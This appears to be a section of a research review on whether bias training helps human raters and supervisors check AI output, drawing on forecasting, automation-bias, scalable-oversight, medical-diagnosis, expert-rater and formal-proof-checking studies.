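Forecasting provides a harder test, because forecasts can be checked against what happens. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports on the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in a tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. Over two years, its volunteers estimated the probability of 199 events, such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. The researchers gave some randomly chosen volunteers about 45 minutes of training in probability, which taught them to start from how often similar events happen, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence and confirmation bias.

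Mellers and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance, and so a 10% chance of not happening, gets

(0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02

if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. In the first year, untrained people working alone averaged 0.44 on forecasts from a question's first week, and those with probability training averaged 0.40. On a yes-or-no question, that is the difference between giving 53% and 55% to the outcome that actually occurs. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that training of less than an hour improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% in each of the tournament's four years.

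The gain is small, but it lasted for months and applied to events that nobody could have practised on. Some of it probably came from learning useful methods, such as checking how often similar events happen, rather than from resisting bias. Teamwork helped more than training did. In the last week of a question, untrained people who worked in teams had an average score of 0.22, where lower is better. People who worked alone averaged 0.31 without training and 0.29 with probability training.

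The forecasters were volunteers with university degrees, and they could see their scores as questions closed. Supervisors of AI systems often never learn whether a judgment was right, so they may have less chance to build on a short course.

### Whether the gains last and carry over

Korteling and colleagues looked for studies that tested people at least two weeks after training, or on a realistic decision outside the training (transfer). They found only 12, nearly all of them on training with games or videos, and just one, by Sellier and colleagues, had properly tested transfer. Korteling's team suspects that people often learn a trick for a certain type of question without otherwise changing how they think. A student might learn to look for contrary evidence when given a hypothesis to test, but still favour evidence for their own opinions. The team concludes that there is too little evidence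 that debiasing substantially improves real-life decisions.

The 19% figure from the racing case is the relative fall in bad choices, but part of their case depends on misreading it to mean that training carried over for only 19% of the students. They also excluded studies that measured better performance without measuring a particular bias, which rules out evidence like that from the forecasting tournament. But they are right that one study without random assignment is weak evidence for transfer. Also, none of the experiments with *Missing* involved judging AI output.

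Some evidence suggests that people learn more than a trick. Morewedge and colleagues tested players on six forms of confirmation bias, only three of which their game had taught. Eight weeks later, players had improved at least as much on the other three as on the ones they had been taught. Those tests were still questionnaires, unlike the racing case, which differed from the game in subject, format and setting. The students had no reason to connect the two.

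The racing case also gives a rough idea of how long the benefit lasts. Among students who had played the game no more than 11 days earlier, 56.8% chose to race, compared with 63.2% of those who had played it six or seven weeks earlier. The difference could easily be chance, but the later group had only 57 people, so the researchers could not rule out that the benefit was fading.

A university course produced much longer-lasting results. Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, compared 113 students in critical thinking classes with 284 in other philosophy classes. The critical thinking classes began with easy cases, such as someone who eats a chocolate bar, gets acne the next day and blames the chocolate. Once students agreed that a correlation alone does not establish a cause, they spent the rest of the semester learning to notice the same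 mistake in harder cases, such as arguments about capital punishment. They learned other rules the same way, including one against sticking with a plan because of money or effort they can't get back (honouring sunk costs).

Before and after the course, students rated how strongly a set of facts supported a conclusion, from 1 (no reason to accept it) to 7 (a very strong reason). On the sunk-cost question, where the right answer was 1, the trained students' average fell from 5.37 to 1.41, while the other students stayed at about 5.5. Sixteen months later, on a new question, the trained students averaged 1.86 and the others 4.17. The results for three other errors were similar but less dramatic. The course made no clear difference to a fifth error, the gambler's fallacy (expecting a run of bad luck to even out), which few students committed even before the course.

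These effects are far larger than the average in Swaryandini and colleagues' review, and the amount of practice may be the reason. But it could also be that students chose their own classes, that the survey asked only one question about each error, or that one of the researchers who ran it taught the course. Only 94 students answered the last survey, and 28 of them were trained. Its questions were new but had the same format as earlier ones, so the study is better evidence that people remember a rule than that they apply it in unfamiliar settings.

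Bishop and colleagues also included two arguments that did support their conclusions, to check whether the course had simply taught students to reject everything, which would be a serious fault in a rater. At the end of the semester, trained students rated these arguments at 3.97 and 5.88, and the other students rated them at 4.24 and 6.12. The course may have made students slightly harsher on good arguments, but much less than on bad ones.

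### People who think they are less biased than others

The bias blind spot could undermine training from the start, since a rater who thinks bias is other people's problem has little reason to pay attention. Heerma van Voss and colleagues explain that people look inward for signs of their own bias and find none, because they can't observe how their intuitions arise. They judge others by their actions, which makes bias easier to see.

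Training has had mixed success against the blind spot. Students who had played *Missing* before the racing case showed less of it than untrained students and were less confident in their decisions. But Korteling and colleagues describe two experiments by other teams with a similar game, and only one reduced the blind spot. In Heerma van Voss and colleagues' experiment, the blind spot shrank a little, but both analysts and students still rated themselves less biased than average.

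Those self-ratings had no detectable relation to how much confirmation bias people showed, and the two did not change together. People can therefore become less biased while still believing they are less biased than everyone else. So a developer cannot rely on raters to judge who needs training or whether it worked, and would have to test them on outputs of known quality.

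## How do biases affect people who check AI output, and what helps?

People who check AI output tend to trust it too much, and checking can make them trust it more. One reason is confirmation bias. Another is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without giving enough weight to contrary evidence. The evidence on both comes from studies in which people checked the work of a model or another automated aid.

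### Research that strengthened wrong answers

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, had 106 freelancers answer 48 questions each on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the freelancers first moved a slider to show how likely they thought each one was. They then read GPT-4's answer and explanation and moved the slider again. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, and gave a last estimate. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, and the instructions described it as "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

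For each answer, half of them also received six research questions that the same model had written to help them check it. For a Lojban sentence about crying at a funeral, the model suggested looking up the two candidate translations' verbs, one of which meant "scream".

The freelancers with this guidance got 73% of the answers right and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anyone who had copied the model's answers would have scored 75%. The guidance may have been too poor to help, since experts judged only 39% of the suggested questions likely to lead a layperson to the right answer when the model was wrong.

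On average, doing research made the freelancers more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Many took finding no contradiction as confirmation. One, confused by a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". The freelancers did show some discernment, moving further towards the model's answer when it was right than when it was wrong.

Becoming surer of a wrong answer is not always a reasoning error. Suppose a supervisor thinks a model's answer has a 75% chance of being right, and that a search finds a contradiction 10% of the time when the answer is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong. If she finds no contradiction, she should raise her estimate to

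(0.75 × 0.9) / (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.7) ≈ 79%

If she finds one, she should lower it to 50%. Over many wrong answers her estimates would average about 71%, so research should generally make her less sure of them. The freelancers became more sure, which suggests that they misjudged the evidence. They may have given too much weight to whatever supported the model, which is confirmation bias, or failed to recognise a contradiction in a field they didn't know, which is ignorance. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. The model was wrong on only 12 questions, so misleading search results for a few of them could also have affected the average.

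The freelancers received no debiasing training. Their instructions, which Recchia and colleagues reproduce in a longer version of the paper, explain how to record the research, use the slider and follow the suggested questions. The study shows how people without such training go wrong, so it is not evidence that training fails.

Lack of effort is another possible explanation. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that resembled their own work, while five of the nine used online workers with little knowledge of the task or stake in it. But Recchia and colleagues offered 39 of their freelancers $15 for each correct answer, which gave them a stake in the result but no expertise, and they too became more confident in the model's mistakes.

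Ten other people did the same research without seeing the model's answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the answers, and two scored only 50% and 58%. Seeing the answers may have helped weak researchers and held back strong ones, but ten people are too few to be sure, and Recchia and colleagues did not assign them to the group at random.

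### Deferring to the model can pass for oversight

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier, more encouraging experiment, in which people answered multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects. People got 57% right on their own, the model got 66% at its best, and people who could chat with the model got 75%. Participants described cross-examining the model, for example by asking about each option separately and restarting the conversation to see whether its answer changed. Bowman and colleagues were encouraged, but did not think the method would be good enough to oversee much more capable systems.

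Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found little sign that cross-examination had helped. People sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did best on questions where they sent none. The same pattern appeared when the experiment was repeated with a stronger model. This may be because hard questions lead to longer conversations, but the pattern also fits a simple strategy of answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest.

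A person who answers the questions they know and copies the model on the rest can score higher than either would alone, without checking any of the model's answers. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40% of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest. Alone, they score 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 55%. If they copy a model that is right on 66% of the questions they don't know, they score 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.66, or about 80%.

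However, such a person catches the model's mistakes only on questions they could have answered without it. As models improve, they learn to answer those questions too, so more and more of their remaining mistakes are on questions where the person defers, and the person approves all of these. The combined score may look excellent by then, but only because the model's own score is excellent.

Bowman and colleagues' other task is harder to explain this way. People had five minutes to answer questions about a story of some 5,000 words, too long to read in that time. They scored 49% alone, the model scored 67%, and people with the model scored 77%. Recchia and colleagues found no link between the length of these conversations and accuracy. Participants had asked the model for quotations and then found them in the story. People may therefore improve on a model's accuracy when the model gives them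 evidence they can check quickly.

### Warnings and practice with real failures

The easiest remedy is to tell people that the machine makes mistakes. In *EduPanel* (2026), by Dong, Lin and Lee, 12 people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy. They then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. Their instructions were to "verify, don't copy". The researchers had altered some of the AI scores by at least two points, choosing errors that a person could detect from the video.

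The experts disagreed with 44% of the altered scores but only 10% of the sound ones, so they were not rejecting scores indiscriminately. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. However, they revised their own ratings only slightly more often when the AI score was altered (21%) than when it was sound (17%). The study had no group without the warning, so we can't tell how much the warning contributed. The experts had also given their own scores before they saw the AI's, which may have protected them more than the warning did.

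Other evidence on warnings is mixed. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, cites a flight simulation in which people who learned about automation bias and were told to verify the system did better than a control group. But a 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions", even in experts. Both findings can be true if instruction reduces the bias without eliminating it.

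Practice with an aid that fails seems to work better than a warning alone. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), had 23 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid might fail. For about half of them, the aid missed two of ten faults during training, and they received feedback on whether they had noticed. For the others, it worked perfectly.

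In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. This fault was overlooked by 80% of the students who had only received the warning, compared with 18% of those who had practised with failures. When the aid missed another fault later, the figures were 22% and 18%. Experiencing one real failure had apparently helped the warned group about as much as practice had helped the others.

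However, the benefit was narrow. When the last fault triggered an alarm with a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students followed the diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups. Practice with missed alarms had taught students to watch for missed alarms, but not to question a diagnosis. In an earlier experiment described by Bahner and colleagues, wrong diagnoses during training made people check diagnoses more thoroughly, but not monitor more closely when no alarm sounded. By analogy, a rater who has practised on invented citations might still trust a model's arithmetic.

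Practice with wrong diagnoses did make people less likely to accept them later. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) used a similar simulation with 88 students and told all of them always to cross-check the aid. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, two of these students (4.5%) followed it, compared with nine of the others (20.4%). These numbers are small, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The effect seemed to last through as many as 20 correct diagnoses, but the longest sessions took only two hours, so this is weak evidence about a job that lasts months.

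Five of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading needed to tell that it was wrong. Four of these five seem to have taken in little or nothing of what they looked at. A log showing that a supervisor opened the right files is therefore weak evidence that they checked the work.

More recent evidence leaves open how far these lessons apply to modern AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. The public followed wrong advice from an AI system in 9.0% of cases and the cadets in 3.9%, but the cadets were not similarly better at accepting correct advice. Their training may have made them more careful, but the academy also selects its students. Neither this study nor *EduPanel* randomly assigned people to training, so the spacecraft simulations remain better evidence about the effects of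 practice.

In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, participants saw the correct answer after every question, but their accuracy when using the model rose by an average of only 0.7 percentage points between the first and second halves of the work. The questions covered many subjects, so what participants learned from one may not have helped with the next.

### Changing what people see and when

A developer can hide an AI system's answer until people have made up their own minds, instead of training them to resist it. Bowman and colleagues cite earlier research in which people working with AI did worse if they saw its answer and reasons before attempting the problem. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' main study gave an estimate before seeing the answer, but it was usually little more than a guess. They did their research afterward, when the answer could already influence what they looked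 for.

Hiding the model's answer also deprives people of help when the model is right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. Seeing the model's top two answers made people much more accurate when the model was right but no more accurate when it was wrong, and they adopted its wrong answers more often than not. Other people answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answers. They showed no such overreliance, but when the model was right, they were 25 percentage points less accurate than the people who saw its answers.

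Showing people the case for both sides is a compromise, similar to asking them to consider the opposite. Recchia and colleagues tried it in a preliminary experiment with 192 people, who could question a model that was right 75% of the time. Everyone received tips on questioning it, including a warning that long explanations can deceive. Half also read the model's arguments for each of the two answers. They moved less towards the model's own answer than the other half did and were more accurate when it was wrong, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

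Overall, people who read both arguments scored 73%, compared with 69% for those who did not. Neither group beat the model, and the planned test found no clear benefit from the arguments. People gave less accurate probabilities after reading both arguments, probably because doubting a model that is usually right can also lead to errors.

### Workload, strain and rare errors

Training doesn't change the conditions people work in. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch an automated system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. Anthropic's testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, notes that earlier findings on time pressure conflict and that its effect may depend on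 the task.

A little extra work can also discourage people from correcting errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions they believed came from AI. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. If approving an output takes one click and rejecting it requires a written reason, a developer can expect raters to approve some bad outputs, however well they reason. Making approval and rejection equally easy would probably cost less than a training course.

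Strain may also bias raters, though this concern is more speculative. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests that raters under prolonged stress may come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and validation. If a fifth of labels came from strained raters, and strain made them 15 percentage points more likely to choose such replies, the pooled preference would shift by 3 percentage points (0.2 × 15). The evidence that rating work causes strain comes mainly from content moderators, who see disturbing material all day, and it is unknown whether strain changes preference ratings.

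Catching rare errors may be the hardest of these problems, because it gets harder as AI improves. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that people become complacent more easily when a system is highly reliable. In one experiment it describes, participants noticed more failures when an aid failed more often, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

Complacency is partly a reasonable response to how long checking takes. If a model is wrong a quarter of the time and each check takes 20 minutes, even a perfect checker spends an average of 80 minutes for every error found. If the model is wrong once in a hundred answers, that rises to more than 33 hours. Supervisors will also seldom see the real failures that kept the students alert. A developer could make up for this by planting known errors in the ordinary work, but the narrow benefit in the spacecraft experiments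 suggests that people would mostly learn to catch the kinds of error it planted.

### The European Union's awareness requirement

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets rules for human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. Providers must supply these systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to remain aware that they may rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. This requirement was originally due to apply to most such systems from 2 August 2026. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety rules. The article does not generally cover raters whose verdicts train a chatbot.

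Awareness is a weak safeguard on its own. The students who overlooked the first missed alarm had been warned, and the freelancers who grew more confident in GPT-4's mistakes knew it was sometimes wrong. The Act requires more than awareness. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits and override its output, and the organisations that use it must give them the necessary training and authority. But a lecture on automation bias is easier to arrange and document than practice with the system's own failures, so an organisation that just wants to comply may well provide only the lecture.

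## Can training make up for missing knowledge?

Warning the lay rater about automation bias does not teach them the fact about lithium that they lack. But in real cases it is often hard to tell whether someone lacked a fact or failed to use it, and the two problems call for different training. Medical researchers have argued over this since the early 2000s and have run trials of both kinds of training.

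### Bias or ignorance in the clinic

*Cognitive debiasing 1* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013) describes a man of 55 who came to a walk-in clinic near closing time, complaining of constipation. His lower back hurt and his legs tingled. The doctor prescribed a stronger laxative. That night the man could not urinate, and doctors at a hospital found that something was pressing on the nerves at the base of his spine. Surgeons operated at once, and he recovered. Without the operation, he might have permanently lost control of his bladder.

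Croskerry and colleagues blame bias. The doctor stopped looking after finding a plausible diagnosis and paid too little attention to the symptoms that didn't fit it. They think most such errors begin in fast, intuitive thinking, and that a doctor who has learned which situations tend to cause a bias can pause and check the first impression with slower analysis. They acknowledge that direct evidence from medicine was scarce, but reviews of past mistakes seemed to support them. One review of 100 diagnostic errors attributed only about 3% to missing knowledge.

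But the same case could be one of ignorance. A doctor who had never properly learned that back pain with tingling legs can mean trapped nerves would have had nothing to check the first impression against. Looking back at a mistake seldom shows whether bias or ignorance caused it. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues, in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?* (2017), asked specialists in diagnostic error to identify the biases in written cases. The specialists hardly agreed on which biases were present, and they found about twice as many when the diagnosis turned out to be wrong, although the doctor's reasoning was the same.

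Geoffrey Norman, who studies medical education at McMaster University in Canada, is a leading critic of the bias view. In *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues (2024) argue that both fast and slow thinking produce errors, and that the cause is "lack of access to the appropriate knowledge". Norman's group had concluded in 2017 that teaching doctors to recognise biases does not reduce errors, but that exercises in reorganising their knowledge bring small but consistent gains.

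The dispute is still open. In the lecture *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, Ginsburg (2025) teaches trainee emergency doctors that medical errors are largely due to faulty thinking rather than missing knowledge. Those who blame bias also have a fair reply to Norman. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* points out that doctors already spend years acquiring knowledge and still make mistakes.

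### Courses on bias

Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014), in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, tested the kind of course that Croskerry had proposed. Cognitive forcing means watching one's own thinking for signs of a particular bias and then taking a set step to counter it. In a 90-minute seminar, 145 medical students learned about two biases: stopping the search after a first diagnosis, and availability bias, which means judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. They practised on cases and received feedback. Another 46 students had that time for private study instead.

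More than three weeks later, both groups took the same exam. Some cases had a second diagnosis, and 52% of the trained students looked for it, compared with 48% of the others. In other cases, a common disease was the tempting answer but a rarer one was correct. About 45% of each group got these right.

This is weaker evidence against such courses than it looks, because the researchers did not assign students at random and had so few untrained students that they could reliably detect only a difference of about 20 percentage points or more. They would probably have missed an improvement of 10 points, roughly what general debiasing training achieves. However, *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) reports a randomised trial of doctors that also found no gain in accuracy, though the doctors who used the tool believed that it worked. By contrast,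 *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* cites an experiment without full randomisation in which final-year students who had learned about biases did better on five cases written to provoke those biases.

### Two hours with look-alike diseases

Sílvia Mamede, who had co-written the 2013 paper with Croskerry, later tried the other approach. Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020) recruited 91 doctors in their second year of specialist training at eight Brazilian teaching hospitals for *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*.

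Each doctor first spent two hours studying diseases that cause either chronic diarrhoea or jaundice, with the group chosen at random. For each written case, the doctor gave a diagnosis and then filled in a table of the findings that supported it, the findings that counted against it and the expected findings that were absent. They did the same for the alternative diagnoses and listed the features that distinguished the diseases. Finally, they compared their table with one by four experts and marked the features they had missed.

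A week later the doctors took part in what they thought were two separate studies. In one, they rated how likely suggested diagnoses were. A random half saw a case of inflammatory bowel disease, which causes diarrhoea, and the rest saw a case of viral hepatitis, which causes jaundice. This was meant to make that disease come to mind more easily. They then diagnosed six new cases. Three resembled bowel disease and three resembled hepatitis, but all six had other causes.

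Every doctor had studied one group of diseases and not the other, so the trial produced four average scores, where 1 means that every diagnosis was right:

| | Doctors who had studied the diseases | Doctors who had not |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing a misleading case | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Without a misleading case | 0.41 | 0.36 |

Two hours of study raised diagnostic accuracy from 0.24 to 0.40 when people had first seen a misleading case. When they had not, the difference between 0.36 and 0.41 could easily be chance. So the exercise mostly stopped a recent case from misleading people. It did not make them better diagnosticians in general, or even clearly better at diagnosing these diseases.

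The training also seems to have protected doctors only on the diseases it covered. The doctors who scored 0.24 had spent their two hours on the other group of diseases, so they too had practised listing evidence against their first idea, but this was not enough. The study had no untrained group, however, so the habit may have helped a little.

The trial used written cases and a one-week delay. A later experiment, *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, failed to reproduce the effect of the misleading case, an effect the trial's design depends on. Its researchers suspect that their cases suggested too many possible diseases for any one to stay in mind.

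A companion study, *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* (Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues, 2020), examined knowledge that doctors already had. In Rotterdam, 62 trainee doctors saw misleading cases and then diagnosed similar ones. They then took a knowledge test, with two seconds to judge whether each finding belonged to a given disease. The half who knew the distinguishing features better gave the misleading diagnosis in an average of 0.35 of four cases, compared with 0.97 for the other half. Both halves spent about 80 seconds on each of these cases, so slower thinking cannot explain the difference. The study did not assign doctors their knowledge, so the two halves may have differed in other ways, though they reported similar experience.

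Together, the studies suggest that some mistakes that look like bias come from ignorance. A doctor who mistakes coeliac disease for a bowel disease they saw last week seems to be reasoning badly, but teaching the features that distinguish the two can prevent the mistake. The line between bias and ignorance is less sharp than the definitions imply, because a doctor may have learned a feature but be unable to recall it when it matters. If the doctor would have to study the subject again to recall it, the failure is closer to ignorance, and a course on biases is the wrong remedy.

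This is a problem for anyone who trains supervisors of AI. Two hours of study protected qualified doctors against only one kind of confusion within one group of diseases, but a rater may face a new subject with every answer.

### What expert raters add

Developers can instead hire people who already know the subject. Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *GPQA*, measured how much that matters on hard questions. Specialists wrote 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other specialists in the same fields got 65% right. Skilled people from outside the field got 34%, even though they could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Guessing would give 25%. Intelligence and diligence did little to make up for years of study. The best models have since overtaken those specialists, so the questions are now mainly of historical interest as a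 test of AI.

Medical studies suggest that lay raters struggle even to judge answers, which may be easier than finding them. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) showed laypeople answers to patients' questions without revealing who had written them. The laypeople rated as valid 95% of the AI answers that a panel of physicians had found accurate, and 87% of those the panel had mostly doubted or rejected. They accepted only 81% of the answers written by doctors. The AI answers came from GPT-3, a model from 2020, so newer models' errors may be even harder to spot.

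Verdicts like these carry very little information. If half of a model's answers are accurate, the chance that an answer is accurate, given that a layperson has approved it, is

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.87) ≈ 52%

That is barely better than the 50% one would assume without asking anybody. Averaging more raters of the same kind makes the approval rates more precise, but the small difference between 95% and 87% may have little effect if training also rewards a clear style.

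*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of rater on more recent models. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers by ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 questions from an online medical forum. The physicians saw clear differences between the models, while the laypeople rated all three about equally well. The ChatGPT answers that physicians rated more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. Training on ease of understanding alone might therefore make medical answers less accurate and complete. The groups were small, and part of the contrast comes from the questionnaire, because physicians rated accuracy and possible harm while laypeople rated clarity, usefulness and trust.

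Experts add less where ordinary people already have the relevant knowledge, as fluent speakers do when judging whether a comment is insulting. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), six German speakers who had passed a qualification round labelled TikTok comments for hate speech. An expert who labelled 120 of the same comments agreed with the majority on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the six had been unanimous. A developer could run the same cheap check on any task by having an expert label a small sample before paying for experts throughout.

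Such checks matter because experts are scarce and expensive. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) notes that existing reward models often outperform non-expert raters, so only the best human labels can improve them. It adds that people qualified to judge long answers are notoriously hard to hire. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models that handle images, the researchers offered specialists $250 an hour and still had trouble getting them to agree with each other. Asking them to concentrate on major errors and omissions helped.

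It is harder to say how much expert labels improve the finished model. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) trained reward models on labels from specialists with relevant degrees, work experience or language skills, and these models beat the previous best by about 10 percentage points on two tests. But nobody collected lay labels for the same items, so the choice of tasks or the underlying model may explain as much of the gain as the raters' expertise does.

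Expertise does not remove the other failures either. In Shekar and colleagues' study, physicians who knew which answers came from AI gave them lower ratings, while physicians who did not know rated them about the same as doctors' answers. Experts can also disagree for good reasons. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three specialists mostly agreed about how empathetic a conversation was, but disagreed often enough that the researchers advise against treating expert labels as the truth.

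### When no human knows the answer

For some questions there is no expert to hire. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a well-known open problem about many-dimensional shapes. The optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts described it in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!* (2026), and the mathematician Gil Kalai described it in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (2026).

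The conjecture concerns polyhedra, shapes with flat sides. On a cube, one can walk from any corner to any other along at most three edges. Shapes with more sides in more dimensions may need longer walks. The conjecture held that the walks never get very long. More exactly, it held that there is one polynomial P, a formula such as n²d, for which

longest necessary walk ≤ P(n, d)

for every polyhedron with n sides in d dimensions. To disprove it, one has to show that whichever polynomial anybody picks, some polyhedron needs a longer walk.

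Nobody knew the answer beforehand, so a supervisor could hardly have used it to judge this proof. Instead, the proof was checked with a program called Lean, which accepted it. To use Lean, someone writes the statement, its definitions and every step of the argument in a formal language. A small core program then checks whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and rejects the whole proof if any step does not. The author's fame and how fluent or confident the writing sounds don't affect the result. A person who cannot follow the argument can therefore rely on the proof, just as someone who cannot do long division can rely on a calculator.

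Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Suppose someone had left out the number of sides and stated that no polynomial in the dimension alone limits the length of the walk. This sounds similar, but flat polygons are enough to prove it. A polygon with 1,000 sides has only two dimensions, but its opposite corners are 500 edges apart, and adding more sides increases that distance without limit. Lean would accept a proof of this easier statement just as it would accept a proof of the intended one.

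Somebody who understands the conjecture has to read the statement and definitions to rule out such a slip. They also have to check the assumptions, because Lean lets authors add their own, and a false one can make anything provable. This takes knowledge, though far less than following the whole proof. There is still a risk of a fault in the core program, but it is small because the program is short and many people have examined it.

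The method therefore requires people to specify formally what counts as a correct answer, rather than to know the answer themselves. It works for mathematics and some software, where people can write such a specification. Nobody can write one for the ibuprofen answer, because it would have to define a safe dose for a particular patient, and that definition would contain the medical knowledge that the rater lacks.

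### How a novice chooses between experts

Where no checker exists, a supervisor without the knowledge has to rely on someone who has it. Suppose the lay rater asks two pharmacists about the lithium answer and they disagree. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could reasonably choose between experts who disagree. He considered five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, assessments by people who evaluate experts (including the experts' qualifications), the experts' interests and biases, and their past records.

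The experts' arguments are a poor guide because they rest on claims that the novice cannot check. Goldman allows that a novice may learn something indirectly, by noticing that one expert answers every objection and the other does not. But that may only show which expert is better at arguing, and an AI system trained for approval may become very good at arguing.

Counting experts works only if they reached their views at least partly on their own. If each pharmacist is right 80% of the time and both answers seemed equally likely beforehand, one pharmacist's word makes an answer 80% likely. If a second agrees after working it out separately, the figure rises to

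0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 94%

If the second just repeats the first, the figure stays at 80%. Goldman's example is a guru with devoted followers, whose agreement adds nothing however many there are. The same problem arises when a supervisor asks one AI model several times, or several models trained on similar data, because the answers may share a mistake.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence of whom to trust. A novice cannot work out when the next eclipse will be, but anyone can look up on the day and see whether the astronomer was right. After checking enough such predictions, a novice can learn whom to trust on questions they still cannot answer themselves. The weakness of this method is that the novice must extend trust earned on questions with visible answers to questions without them. A track record also shows how often a source is right, but not which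 of its answers are wrong. The freelancers who checked GPT-4's answers faced this difficulty.

### Knowing when not to judge

A supervisor who cannot judge an answer or find a trustworthy guide can still decline to give a verdict. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), two annotators, one a specialist in code and mathematics, checked the results of an automated system. The material was so varied that they marked some items "unfamiliar" instead of guessing. Even when they did judge, they told the researchers they could not be certain that a revised answer contained no new mistakes.

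Abstaining helps only if people know when they are likely to be wrong. Suppose a rater judges 90% of answers correctly in the subjects he knows, which make up 40% of his work, and half of the answers correctly in the rest. If he judges everything, 66% of his verdicts are correct. Skipping the unfamiliar subjects raises that to 90%, but skipping the same number of answers at random leaves it at 66%. He needs to be well calibrated, meaning that when he feels 90% sure, he is right about 90% of the time.

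People are not reliably good at this. Shekar and colleagues also asked laypeople to guess whether a doctor or an AI system had written each answer. About half the guesses were right, no better than chance, yet average confidence was close to 4 out of 5 for both right and wrong guesses. The task tested whether people could identify the author, not whether they knew medicine, but it is discouraging that their confidence didn't drop when they were wrong.

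Doctors seem to have some sense of when they might be wrong within their own field. In *Reflecting on diagnostic errors* (2015), Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues let trainee doctors return to cases they had diagnosed quickly. The doctors had spent longer on the cases they got wrong and chose to revisit those more often, but they changed only 8% of the wrong diagnoses. Their doubts rarely led them to the right answer, so a supervisor with similar doubts would do better to pass the case on than to think about it for longer.

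General training can also address poor calibration, which is part of the problem of ignorance. Overconfidence was among the biases that responded well to practice with good feedback, and a rater can learn how far to trust his own certainty without first learning pharmacology. He would need practice in the subjects he will rate because, as with the weather forecasters, good calibration in one field may not carry over to others. The rating tool also has to let him abstain without losing pay. The answers he skips will often be the difficult ones that the developer most wanted judged, but the developer will at least know which they are and can send them to someone better qualified.

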